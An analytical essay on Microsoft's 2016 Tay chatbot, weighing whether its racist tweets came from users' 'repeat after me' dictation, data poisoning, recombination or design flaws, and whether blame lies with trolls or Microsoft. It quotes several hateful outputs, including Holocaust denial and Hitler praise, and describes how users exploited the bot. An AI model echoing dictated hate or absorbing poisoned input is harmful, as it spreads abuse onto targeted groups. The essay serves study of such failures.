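# Was Microsoft's Tay racist, or did it reflect its users? The dispute over how the press framed the incident

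## What Tay was and how its offensive tweets came about

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It imitated an American woman of about nineteen. It posted racist, antisemitic and sexist messages, some of which praised Hitler or denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft withdrew it about 16 hours after its launch. People have often cited Tay in arguments about artificial intelligence since then. Some describe it as a machine that became racist, some as a careless product, and some as a harmless program that vandals abused. Which description fits best depends partly on how the offensive sentences got into Tay's tweets.

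### Sixteen hours in March

Microsoft's research division and the team behind its search engine, Bing, built Tay. The company called it an experiment in "conversational understanding" and aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24. A spokeswoman told CNNMoney (2016) that Tay was meant for entertainment, but that Microsoft would apply what it learned to future products. People could reach Tay on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. It told jokes, shared horoscopes, played games such as Two Truths and a Lie, and asked people for selfies to comment on.

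Microsoft based Tay on the technology of XiaoIce, an earlier chatbot with 20 million registered users, mostly on Chinese social media (Neff and Nagy, 2016, *Talking to Bots*). Microsoft published very little about the material that went into Tay itself. On the bot's web page, quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* when Tay was released, Microsoft named anonymised public data as the main source and said that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered" it. Microsoft did not say which public data it used or how much. The page also credited a writing staff that included improvisational comedians.

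Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day from outside on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 that Wednesday a thread about Tay opened on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan whose regulars enjoy provoking people. For some hours they baited the bot more or less at random. Then, at about 16:50, a Twitter user stumbled on the phrase "repeat after me", which made Tay post back whatever text the user supplied. Five minutes later somebody put instructions on /pol/, with a working example. (Thomas gives no time zone, so these times are better evidence for the order of events than for how long Tay had been running.)

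Just after midnight Tay posted a goodnight message and stopped tweeting. On the morning of 24 March Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets and told reporters that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". It then blamed a "coordinated attack". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He admitted to a "critical oversight" but did not say what the company had overlooked.

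Tay came back online once, on 30 March. Microsoft said staff had activated the account inadvertently during testing, according to NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*. Meyer (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* that Tay was stuck in a loop and talking to itself. It sent "You are too fast, please take a rest" to hundreds of accounts and posted that it was smoking marijuana in front of the police. Microsoft took Tay down again, and in December it released a different chatbot, Zo.

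Sources differ slightly on how many tweets Tay posted. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) and several other accounts give more than 96,000, while Neff and Nagy give about 93,000. The lower figure describes the account at the end of April, after Microsoft had deleted tweets, which may explain the gap. Either way, Tay posted roughly a hundred tweets a minute, too many for staff to have read before they went out, let alone written.

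### Where a chatbot's sentences come from

The oldest chatbots followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created in the 1960s, looked for a keyword in the user's message and applied a fixed rule to turn the message into a question. Such rules soon fail in ordinary conversation, which is too varied and depends too much on context.

Machine learning replaces many of the rules with examples. *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (New America, 2019) explains that the method builds generalisations from data. Developers give the program a large number of recorded exchanges, called training data, and it extracts regularities from them, such as which words occur together and which kinds of reply tend to follow which kinds of question. The program can then answer "how was your weekend?" without a rule for that question and without knowing what a weekend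 is. New America makes the same observation about the Holocaust, which Tay could process as a noun with certain associations while having no knowledge of the event.

A program can turn such data into a reply in two ways. It can retrieve one by searching a store of past exchanges for messages that resemble the new one, ranking the replies people gave to those, and posting the top one. A person wrote every sentence it posts this way, though perhaps about something else. A program can also compose a reply piece by piece, using its examples to estimate which words are likely to follow which, as the language models behind today's chat assistants do. The result may be a sentence nobody ever wrote. Hybrid programs put new names into the frame of an old sentence.

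The difference affects what we can infer from an offensive tweet. If a retrieval program posts a slur, somebody put that slur in its stored text. But a retrieval program can also offend by answering the wrong question with an innocent sentence. A composing program can make an offensive claim by combining parts that were harmless in their original context.

Tay seems to have relied mainly on retrieving stored material. Neff and Nagy write that XiaoIce and Tay both stored "conversation scenarios", searched them, and used them to rank possible answers, and that XiaoIce's developers claimed to cover 51 percent of common human conversations this way. A commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay at Microsoft Research, called it a search engine that had nothing to do with AI. The comment is unverified but fits Neff and Nagy's description. Microsoft has not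 disclosed whether Tay also composed sentences of its own.

The word "learn" is also ambiguous, which confuses much of the later argument. Tay's developers trained it before the launch. After the launch, it might have learned from users in either of two senses. First, it could have remembered details about a person to talk to that person better. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* lists nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status among the details it tracked. Second, it could have added users' messages to the material it used to answer everyone. One user's slur could turn up in a conversation with a stranger only if Tay learned in this second sense.

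Microsoft's statements support both the reading that Tay adapted to individual users and the reading that it learned from users in general. Walker (2016), in the magazine *Reason*, quoted a Tay developer's boast that the bot got smarter the more you talked to it. The full quotation is about how it "can speak to you", which sounds like personalisation. Fortune (2016) likewise reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. However, a later history in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes a plan to give Tay a basic grasp of language and then release it online to learn more. The phrase "as it learns" in Microsoft's statement also suggests that the company thought users' messages were changing the bot's behaviour in general.

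### Four routes to an offensive tweet

Tay could have produced an offensive tweet by repeating text on command, by posting to one person something that another had said to it, by combining learned material into something new, or by posting text that Microsoft's staff had written in advance.

Dictation by users is by far the best-documented source of Tay's offensive tweets. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then switched to the command "repeat after me", and Tay tweeted the remark. Neff and Nagy record another user who had Tay repeat the "fourteen words", a white supremacist slogan. In cases like these, the content came entirely from a user's message, not from Tay's training data. Readers often could not tell,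 and somebody who wanted to embarrass Microsoft could screenshot Tay's last tweet without the command above it.

Most people who looked into Tay's "repeat after me" behavior thought Microsoft had built it in, rather than that the bot had learned it. Alex Kantrowitz, the BuzzFeed reporter, said in an interview, KNKX's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016), that Microsoft had programmed it as a game. Thomas argued that a system trained for chat would be poor at obeying commands, so a hand-written rule was the likelier cause, perhaps one that developers had used for testing and forgotten to remove.

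Thomas then looked for the rule in ALICE, an open-source chatbot whose published rules include entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this", and described the results in Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016). The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. When Thomas typed "repeat after me" into a public version of ALICE, it replied with three dots, and the reply scripted in the published file is an instruction to stop playing word games. Only "repeat this" produced an echo. ALICE shows that chatbots of the period had hand-written rules of this general type, but not that Tay contained ALICE's rules. Thomas had no access to Tay's code and said the whole account was extrapolation. A built-in command remains the most probable explanation, though Microsoft has never confirmed it.

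Most people who say that Twitter taught Tay to be racist mean reuse, but reuse is hard to document. BuzzFeed News asserted that users fed Tay hateful language until it began to repeat such things unprompted, but the exchanges its article describes are dictation, along with some picture captions. Thomas also believed in reuse at first, and wrote that dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and become available for later conversations. Thomas withdrew the claim later that day after searching for a case in which Tay reused dictated text and finding none.

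That search was short and done by one person, so it can't rule out reuse. Reuse is certainly possible in other bots. Thomas quotes a programmer whose own chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after going live, and who traced the change in the logs to one vitriolic user. For Tay there are only hints. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) noted that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also posted "i love feminism now". About Caitlyn Jenner, the former athlete who had come out as a transgender woman the year before, it produced both a warm compliment and a denial that Jenner was a real woman, and nobody had asked it to repeat either. A bot that echoed its users' messages would contradict itself like this, but so would one that drew on old tweets by people who disagreed with each other. In the second case,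 the insult would have come from material Tay had before any troll wrote to it.

The best-known candidate for recombination is Tay's reply to a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist: "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge, which quoted the reply, described the conversation up to then as unremarkable, and The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) cited it as proof that not all the bad replies were repetition on command. Thomas agreed after finding a saved copy of the thread, and read the sentence as a template filled with the wrong words. Thomas suggested that a question about Christianity might have produced "Ricky Gervais learn religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity" from the same template, and nobody would have minded. This is plausible,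 but Tay may instead have retrieved a sentence that someone had already written, in full or in large part, as a joke. Neither The Verge nor the Post traced it to an earlier author.

The origin of Tay's answer about the Holocaust is less clear. Asked whether it had happened, Tay replied "It was made up" and added a clapping emoji. Most accounts treat this as something Tay had learned from trolls, and perhaps it was. But a retrieval program answers a question like "did X happen?" by looking for replies that people have given to similar questions, and "it was made up" is an ordinary thing to say about a rumour or the plot of a film. Tay could therefore have produced the tweet without any antisemite being involved, although it was still Holocaust denial. Choosing between these explanations would require seeing what Tay had stored.

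Tay could also turn abusive without a command and with hardly any provocation, as an exchange with a reporter from MIT Technology Review shows. In a tweet, the reporter did little more than doubt that Tay could summarise an encyclopedia entry and mention an earlier question about the singers Katy Perry and Taylor Swift. Tay replied, "taylor swift rapes us daily". The magazine said that Tay's training set "consisted of a bunch of nasty tweets", but that is a guess, since Microsoft never published the data.

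Microsoft's staff wrote some of Tay's blandest replies. New America reports that the bot had prepared responses about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. Tay also ended up with a stock reply about Gamergate, an online campaign that had harassed women in the video game industry. When a user pressed it early on to support the campaign, Tay answered "i think i do". Later it sent almost identical replies to anyone who raised the subject: "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly." The Washington Post took the repetition as a sign that Tay's editors had stepped in during the day. Thomas thought it came from one of the bot's hand-written rules. Both could be right, since an editor could have added the rule that afternoon.

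None of the well-known racist sentences looks like the work of Microsoft's writers, but their text may have contributed to one group of offensive posts. Tay could circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, and when users sent it pictures of Hitler, one came back with the words "swag alert". The caption reads as if somebody had written it for selfies. If so, a harmless joke by Microsoft's staff became offensive because of the picture a user had chosen, not because of anything Tay had learned.

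### What the surviving record can't settle

All four routes are possible, and there is at least suggestive evidence for three of them, but how many of the offensive tweets each one produced is unknown. The strongest claim comes from the blogger Davi Ottenheimer, who was among the first to notice the "repeat after me" pattern. Ottenheimer writes in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* that, among the tens of thousands of tweets examined, the cause of an objectionable one was "almost always dictation". The post gives no count or method, and it describes the examples Ottenheimer had shared on Twitter as a small, non-random sample. It cites The Verge as having reached the same conclusion, but The Verge had written that "many" of the nastiest tweets were copies and that some of the weirder ones had come out unprompted. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said at the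 time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned from hateful users, and that still seems right. A reasonable guess is that dictation produced most of the tweets that made Tay notorious, and that something else produced an unknown number of others.

CIO reported that Microsoft might keep anonymised conversations for up to a year, so the company presumably had logs that could have let it trace each tweet to its source. There is no sign that it ever released them. In *TayTweets Dataset*, a thread on AoIR's mailing list that spring, internet researchers looked for a complete archive but could not find one. *TayAITweets*, a partial collection that a private user uploaded years later under the name Honkware, has between 1,000 and 10,000 entries, at most about a tenth of Tay's tweets. For the main academic article, Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets by people talking about Tay, and they say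 outright that they did not aim to explain how the bot became antisocial.

The disagreement about Tay has continued without the evidence that might have narrowed it. People still disagree about whether the fault lay with the users who supplied the abuse or with the company that built a bot that would publish it. They also disagree about whether a program with no concept of the Holocaust can be racist, and whether a system that learns from people only reflects them or adds something of its own.

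## The view that users misused a working system

On the misuse view, hostile users were at fault for Tay's tweets and the bot was not. Microsoft took roughly this position in March 2016, and so did many people with no stake in the company. In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. Tay did what its makers built it to do: it picked up language from the people who talked to it, and it played along with them.
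2. Hostile users supplied the racism.
3. Whoever supplies the content of a message is its author, whatever machine passes it on.

It follows that the racist tweets were the users' own, and that they merely appeared under Microsoft's account.

This view is hard to reject for dictated tweets. If a user types a white supremacist slogan after "repeat after me" and Tay posts it, the user wrote the slogan and Tay only copied it. A self-described former Tay developer, commenting on Exploring Possibility Space, compared blaming Tay to blaming Google's search engine for an offensive result after a "googlebomb", a prank in which many people link to a page with the same words until it ranks highly for them. The comparison fits because a googlebomb changes what strangers see even though the ranking rule is working as its engineers intended.

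The argument is weaker where no user typed the sentence. Nobody has found a user who wrote Tay's line about Ricky Gervais and Hitler, and some of the other insults may have come from the public data that Microsoft collected before the launch. If supplying the content makes someone the author, Microsoft is partly the author of any that did. The "swag alert" caption on the picture of Hitler would have two authors, since a user chose the picture and Microsoft's staff probably wrote the words. Neff and Nagy argue that nobody can properly understand Tay's collapse without a notion of "symbiotic agency", by which they mean roughly that people and program produced the result together. That notion seems right for the caption but unnecessary for the slogan.

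### Lee's apology as an argument

Peter Lee's post of 25 March, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, is the most careful statement of Microsoft's side. Lee wrote that the team had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. Once comfortable with the results, the team opened Tay to more people on Twitter, expecting the AI to improve with more interaction. Then, Lee wrote, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay".

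Reports disagree about how much filtering Tay had. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* said it was clear that the developers had put no filters on Tay's vocabulary. But sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, and its stock reply about Gamergate looks like it came from a filter. Lee was probably telling the truth about the filters, but they evidently did not stop Tay from praising Hitler.

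Microsoft's earlier statement, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, described a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Lee instead called the effort an attack and referred to a vulnerability rather than to commenting skills. These are computer security terms, and they fit awkwardly with the idea that the program worked. Lee also wrote that the tweets did not represent "how we designed Tay". But if Microsoft built in the "repeat after me" command, as seems likely, Tay was working as designed whenever it obeyed. Lee never identified the vulnerability, which allowed him to leave the matter unresolved. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) pointed out the omission the same day.

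Lee took "full responsibility" too, though for something quite specific: not having seen the possibility ahead of time. He didn't accept that Microsoft was the source of the racism. The two positions are compatible. A bank can apologise to its customers for a bad lock and still hold that the burglars did the stealing. Lee's condition for bringing Tay back had the same shape, since he said Microsoft would wait until it could "better anticipate malicious intent". On this account the malice was all outside the company, and Microsoft's failing was that it had not predicted it. (Whether anybody could have failed to predict it is the main complaint of those who blame the design.)

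### How organised the users were

"Coordinated" can mean that people made and carried out a plan together, or only that they encouraged each other and shared a trick that worked. There is decent evidence that users encouraged each other, but very little that they had a plan.

The best evidence is still Russell Thomas's reading of the threads on 4chan's /pol/ board. Thomas saw no sign that the regulars there knew anything about how Tay worked, and did not think their first hours of abuse had any lasting effect on the bot. People did coordinate loosely once the instructions for "repeat after me" were on the board, sharing the method and showing off their results.

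Other accounts from that week agree that message boards were involved but differ on how much. BuzzFeed News reported that factions on 4chan and 8chan, a similar site with even fewer rules, joined in, but also that Twitter users saw what Tay could be made to post and tried it themselves. Vanian wrote that "many" of the pranksters came from the two sites. The Washington Post credited /pol/ only "in part".

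One of the few available counts comes from Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes, which found 315 replies and over 15 screenshots in a /pol/ thread about Tay. This is not a strong source, and one person can post several replies without ever messaging Tay. Still, the count suggests that at most a few hundred people posted in that thread, while Tay posted about 96,000 tweets. Nobody has published how many of Tay's offensive tweets came from exchanges with people from the boards.

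On the day Microsoft first suggested that users had coordinated their efforts, Walker (2016) questioned the idea in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*. Walker granted that some posters might have been working together, but quoted a Twitter user's remark that "it doesn't take coordination for people to post lulzy things at a chat bot". Walker argued that outsiders constantly mistake a subculture's spontaneous habits for a conspiracy, and found it odd that people who build systems meant to show unplanned behaviour should be so quick to suspect a central plot.

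Later retellings simplify the sequence of events. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes a 4chan post, a few hours after the launch, that linked to Tay's account and urged users to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Such a post may well have existed, but Thomas, who went through the threads within days, described nothing so purposeful before the instructions appeared in the late afternoon. The phrase "coordinated attack" fairly describes part of that evening, but not the whole day.

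### Tay as a case of data poisoning

Security specialists have since made Tay a standard case of data poisoning, which means deliberately feeding a learning system bad examples so that it behaves badly. eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, a chapter in an online textbook, uses Tay as an example.

Microsoft helped to establish the description of Tay as the target of an attack. In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of ways in which people attack machine learning systems. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the catalogue and reported a notable increase in attacks on commercial systems over the previous four years. The case studies included "the Microsoft Tay poisoning", according to VentureBeat's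 *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks*. The catalogue follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's existing list of hacking techniques, which security staff already knew and trusted. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites a survey in which more than 80 percent of companies used ATT&CK.

The entry on Tay in ATLAS, MITRE's current catalogue of attacks on AI, lists 4chan users as the attackers, as copied in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*. According to the entry, Tay used its conversations as training data, hostile users coordinated to exploit this, their language skewed the data, and Tay then repeated such language to innocent users unprompted.

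The classification as data poisoning depends on the last two steps, which have the least evidence. If Tay merely echoed a sentence to the person who had dictated it, that user abused a feature but didn't change the bot. Poisoning requires that the sentence stayed in the system and affected what Tay told other people, which is the claim that Thomas withdrew. IEEE Spectrum offers the reply about Ricky Gervais as proof that Tay had internalised the trolls' language, but no one has shown that a troll taught Tay any part of that sentence. MITRE or Microsoft's security staff may have seen internal records, but the published entry doesn't cite any. Data poisoning is a reasonable hypothesis about Tay, but reference works now state it as fact.

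Other cataloguers have classified the event differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* names Microsoft and the bot as the parties that allegedly harmed Twitter's users, which nearly reverses the roles in ATLAS. The same page uses a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to record three kinds of failure: Tay did not behave as its designers intended, it became unsafe because of its surroundings or inputs, and nobody could adequately monitor or control it while it ran. An MIT scheme has a category for malicious actors and misuse, but the page files Tay under discrimination and toxicity, with "AI" as the cause. Software assigned that last label, so it deserves little weight.

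Even if the poisoning label is correct, it doesn't clear Microsoft. It supports the claim that hostile users supplied the racism, but not the claim that the system was sound. Security specialists routinely hold both that an attacker did wrong and that the owner should have fixed the weakness, and they compile catalogues like ATLAS so that owners will fix such weaknesses.

### Saboteurs or a mirror

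People who blame the users often combine two incompatible accounts. In one, a group of saboteurs corrupted a harmless bot. In the other, Tay reflected society, and people disliked what they saw.

Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) presented Tay as a mirror of its users, starting with the title. It said that modern AI "has a way of mirroring us humans" and that the incident showed that "we ourselves are flawed". Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, cited the old programmers' adage "garbage in, garbage out". But the article also granted that Microsoft could have built filters for subjects like Hitler, and it reported the view of Dennis Mortensen, the head of a start-up that made a scheduling assistant, that Microsoft had chosen to feed fresh conversations into Tay.

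*Learning from Tay*, from the programming-book publisher O'Reilly, argued that artificial intelligence is "our own intelligence (or lack thereof) amplified" rather than an alien mind, and that we can build better systems only if we become better ourselves. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, faulted the engineers for making a "rosy assumption" about whom Tay would meet and forgetting that a bot built to mirror its users will reflect all of them.

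To mirror society, Tay would have had to draw on society, or at least on Twitter, in roughly the right proportions. If, hypothetically, 200 people each got 30 offensive tweets out of Tay, a minute fraction of Twitter's users would have produced 6,000 tweets, about 6 percent of everything Tay posted and far more than the press needed for its screenshots. If Lee was right about the "subset of people", the output is evidence about that subset. It doesn't measure how racist Americans are, just as an online poll doesn't measure public opinion after a message board has stuffed it. Dictated tweets are even weaker evidence, because each reflects one person, who may have picked the most shocking words available without believing them.

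Some writers blamed a particular group of users but also treated Tay as a reflection of the internet in general. *The TayTweets Debacle Is Proof of the Internet's Hopelessness*, in the student magazine *Study Breaks*, blamed the regulars of /pol/ and called Tay a mouthpiece for the internet's "most gleefully hateful constituents". The BBC's *Tay* quoted Lee on the subset of users responsible, but also concluded that Tay had confirmed "what we already knew: people on the internet can be cruel". Lee made a similar generalization near the end of his post, writing that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people".

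Walker's doubts about coordination would support the view that Tay mirrored its users. If hundreds of people who had never heard of /pol/ each decided independently to make a chatbot praise Hitler, that would tell us more about Twitter than a raid by one message board would. Even then, these people had chosen to provoke a bot, and those who chatted with it about horoscopes left no screenshots. The mirror view therefore supports only the modest conclusion that some people enjoy provoking a bot in this way, and that a few of them can dominate a public system that treats every message alike.

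NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes a clearer example of a system reflecting its input. Around 2011, an IBM researcher fed all of Urban Dictionary, a slang dictionary written by its readers, into Watson, the company's question-answering system. Watson could not tell polite language from profanity and swore in answer to a researcher's question, so the team removed the dictionary. Nobody had sabotaged Watson, and its output was a fair sample of what it had been given. Something similar may have happened with Tay if its public data contained ordinary people's insults, but the trolls would not be to blame for that part.

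### The comparison with XiaoIce

One piece of evidence for the misuse view looks almost like an experiment. Microsoft had run XiaoIce, the bot whose technology Tay used, in China for more than a year, and Lee wrote that some 40 million people used it. Vanian put the number who had chatted with it at 15 million, out of 40 million followers on the social network Weibo. By either count, XiaoIce's trial was far bigger than Tay's, and it had produced no comparable scandal. If similar technology behaves well with one set of users and badly with another, the users would seem to have made the difference.

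But XiaoIce also learned language in a different environment from Tay's. Vanian called it a "heavily censored and regulated web", where the authorities would probably have stopped anyone who tried to do to XiaoIce what Twitter users did to Tay. The censors in effect provided a filter that Microsoft didn't have to build, though, as Vanian noted, they filtered for what offended them, which is not the same as what would offend everyone. XiaoIce's good record might therefore mean that Chinese users were kinder, or only that censorship restrained them, and the comparison can't show which.

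Japan would be a better test than China because it has no comparable censorship. BuzzFeed News reported that Microsoft had also released a similar bot there and "never saw anything like this". This gives some support to the misuse view, although the article gives no details of how many people used the Japanese bot or where they talked to it.

The bots may also have differed. Tay had its own American material and writers, but the most important difference may have been its ability to repeat text on command, the feature that embarrassed Microsoft on Twitter. Lee did not mention whether XiaoIce had this feature. If it did not, millions of well-behaved conversations in China are weak evidence of how its users would have used it.

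The comparison with XiaoIce supports the claim that what people feed a chatbot matters a great deal. It can't show that Tay was sound, because a flawed chatbot can also run for years without trouble if nobody tries to exploit it. Lee wrote that Microsoft had wanted to see whether such a bot would be as captivating in "a radically different cultural environment". If the environment was that different, XiaoIce's record was a poor reason to expect Tay to be safe in it.

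## The view that the bias was a fault in Microsoft's design

On the design view, Microsoft was at fault for building a bot that published racist words, even if hostile users supplied every one of them. Sinders (2016) argued in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, the day after the launch, that a bot people can teach to be racist has "a design flaw" and that its maker is to blame. Caroline Sinders designed and tested chatbot software for a living, and saw nothing unusual in what the trolls had done. Sinders wrote that people test any device to see where it breaks, just as players run into the walls of a video game because glitches are fun. Designers should therefore plan for this behavior, in Sinders's view, especially on Twitter, with its long history of harassment.

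Tay called Zoe Quinn, a game developer and one of the main targets of Gamergate, a "whore". *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reproduces Quinn's reply that any designer in 2016 who wasn't asking "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed. Microsoft described the incident as an attack on Tay, but Quinn had attacked nobody and was still insulted. The insult appeared under the name of a bot that one of the world's largest companies was promoting, which gave it an audience that an anonymous troll could not have reached.

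The design view doesn't depend on how each tweet arose, which is an advantage because nobody outside Microsoft can say. Microsoft chose the public data, paid the writers and probably built in "repeat after me". If strangers' messages got into Tay's replies to other people, Microsoft chose that too. But nearly every product that carries text from strangers can carry racist text, and few people would call email badly designed for that reason. So critics also have to show that Microsoft neglected precautions a competent maker would have taken.

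### Precautions other bot-makers took

Twitter in 2016 had a small community of artists and hobbyists who wrote bots, and many were aghast at Tay. Sarah Jeong interviewed several of them for Motherboard, and *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (Rosenberg, 2016) quotes her article at length.

The bot most like Tay was Rob Dubbin's Olivia Taters, which also talked like a teenage girl. In the interview excerpt in Boing Boing (2016), Dubbin described how to keep such a bot decent. Olivia replied only to people who followed it, so it never bothered anyone else. Dubbin ran a word filter, adjusted the bot each time it got past the filter, and deleted bad tweets by hand. Dubbin was amazed that anyone would let a bot tweet "ten thousand times an hour" and expect no regrets. The real figure was nearer 6,000, but Microsoft had still chosen a speed at which nobody could have supervised Tay by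 hand.

Tay replied to people who had not opted in to talking with it. The newsletter Exolymph quotes the poet and programmer Allison Parrish, who got a reply from the bot, before its worst tweets, after sharing a tweet that mentioned its account. Parrish thought the reply broke Twitter's rules for automated accounts, and blocked Tay.

Other bot-makers focused on a bot's inputs and outputs. Darius Kazemi told Jeong that Microsoft should have generated a million replies in a day, skimmed as many as possible and designed out the bad ones. A bot-maker who goes by thricedotted was appalled that anyone would let a program "mindlessly devour" unvetted data. Higgins (2016), in *Making ethical bots, over at Motherboard*, recalls abandoning a bot because the old sheet music it would have drawn on was full of racism.

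Some of this criticism was unfair to Microsoft, which said it had cleaned and filtered Tay's public data. The complaint about vetting applies better to users' messages, if Tay reused them. Kazemi's test might also have missed the main problem, because it would have shown what Tay tended to say in ordinary conversation, not what it would repeat when a user trying to cause trouble dictated the words.

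The simplest precautions were filters. Ingram quotes Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst, who said that Microsoft could have blocked a list of words, narrowed the range of replies or moderated Tay by hand for the first few days. Ftrain's *Meet Tay* quotes a post by Ben Brown, who ran a start-up that made bots, asking why Tay had no topic filter to keep it off the subject of Hitler, at least. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) suggested that developers could also stop the bot from learning from any single user, or keep newly learned material out of its public posts.

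A word list would have caught the slurs but not "It was made up", which is offensive only as an answer to a question about the Holocaust. In a discussion that Sinders led for the website Autostraddle in April 2016, Parrish explained that whether language hurts depends on who says it, where and with what intention, and that a program has little to go on except the words. Nobody can therefore build a bot whose language is always harmless, and Parrish concluded that a maker can't switch on a bot as open-ended as Tay and leave it alone.

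Two people independently proposed labeling a bot's replies, which would take less work than any filter. Kazemi suggested in the same discussion that Tay could have attached a note to each tweet explaining how it had learned to say it. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Wired that labels might one day show where a bot's replies come from. A label reading "a user told me to repeat this" would have weakened the effect of most of the famous screenshots and settled much of the later argument about where the tweets came from.

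### Three kinds of bias

The design view has a theory behind it that is twenty years older than Tay. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They divided such bias by its origin:

- **Preexisting bias** comes from society. It is there in institutions or attitudes before anyone builds the system, and it can get in through a designer's deliberate choice or without anybody noticing.
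- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the technology or from how designers solve a technical problem. If a program lets waiting aircraft take off in alphabetical order of airline, the same airlines always go last.
- **Emergent bias** appears only in use, when a system's users or setting differ from those its designers had in mind. A mathematics game that rewards competition may put pupils at a disadvantage if their culture prizes cooperation.

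Tay plausibly had all three kinds of bias. Any contempt for women, Jews or Black people in its public data, or in what users typed, was preexisting bias. Its technical bias came from processing words without regard to their meaning. The repeat command worked the same way whatever text followed it. If Thomas was right about the template, Tay could also insert Hitler's name into a sentence about religion as readily as Jesus's.

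The emergent bias came from the move to Twitter. Microsoft had designed Tay for young Americans who wanted to swap jokes, and was confident in it partly because of XiaoIce's record under Chinese censorship. On Twitter, Tay's users included people who wanted to see what they could make it say.

The claim that Tay only reflected its users therefore describes where the bias came from. It means that preexisting bias entered through users' messages and that Microsoft had designed Tay for different users. This does not answer the charge that Tay was biased, because in Friedman and Nissenbaum's account a system can be biased without inventing its own prejudice. They wanted designers to learn what biases surround a system and to anticipate where people will use it. New America similarly allows that Tay was "a mirror of sorts" but calls the image "profoundly mediated" and attributes the outcome to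 design choices. Blaming the design does not excuse society either. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020), which applies this earlier work to machine learning, argues for a duty both to correct biased software and to remedy the social causes of the bias.

Tay fits the 1996 definition less neatly than it fits the three categories, though. The definition requires *systematic* discrimination, and a bot that calls feminism a cancer and then declares its love for feminism is hardly systematic. One dictated slogan isn't either. I think (and Parrish's remarks in Autostraddle point this way) 

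that the more systematic bias lay in whom the bot was safe for. Parrish said that makers who never ask who will be in the audience end up building for "people who are just like me". Whatever Tay said about feminism from one minute to the next, its abuse fell on the groups that Twitter's trolls already picked on, and a young white man could chat with it all day without meeting any aimed at him.

The three categories also don't settle who is to blame. Some emergent bias is impossible to foresee, and a designer can hardly be at fault for failing to prevent it.

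### Whether Microsoft could have foreseen it

Bots had repeated users' racist language before Tay. NDTV describes Bot or Not?, a game that Anthony Garvan released in 2014, in which players guessed whether they were talking to a person or a bot. The bot learned from its earlier conversations. After the game became popular on Reddit, Garvan typed "Hi!" and got a racial slur in reply. A handful of players had noticed that the bot reused people's phrases and had spammed it with racist ones.

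In 2015 Coca-Cola ran a campaign that automatically turned unpleasant tweets into cute pictures made of text. A staff member at the website Gawker realised that the company's account would arrange the "fourteen words" in the shape of a balloon dog. Gawker then built a bot that made the account republish passages from *Mein Kampf*.

Users had corrupted Garvan's bot through its reuse of their words, and Coca-Cola's through something very like dictation, so there were public examples of both ways in which users could have got racism out of Tay. In Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, Azhar cited an older precedent, nearly two decades of internet users pushing online votes and similar systems to the limit.

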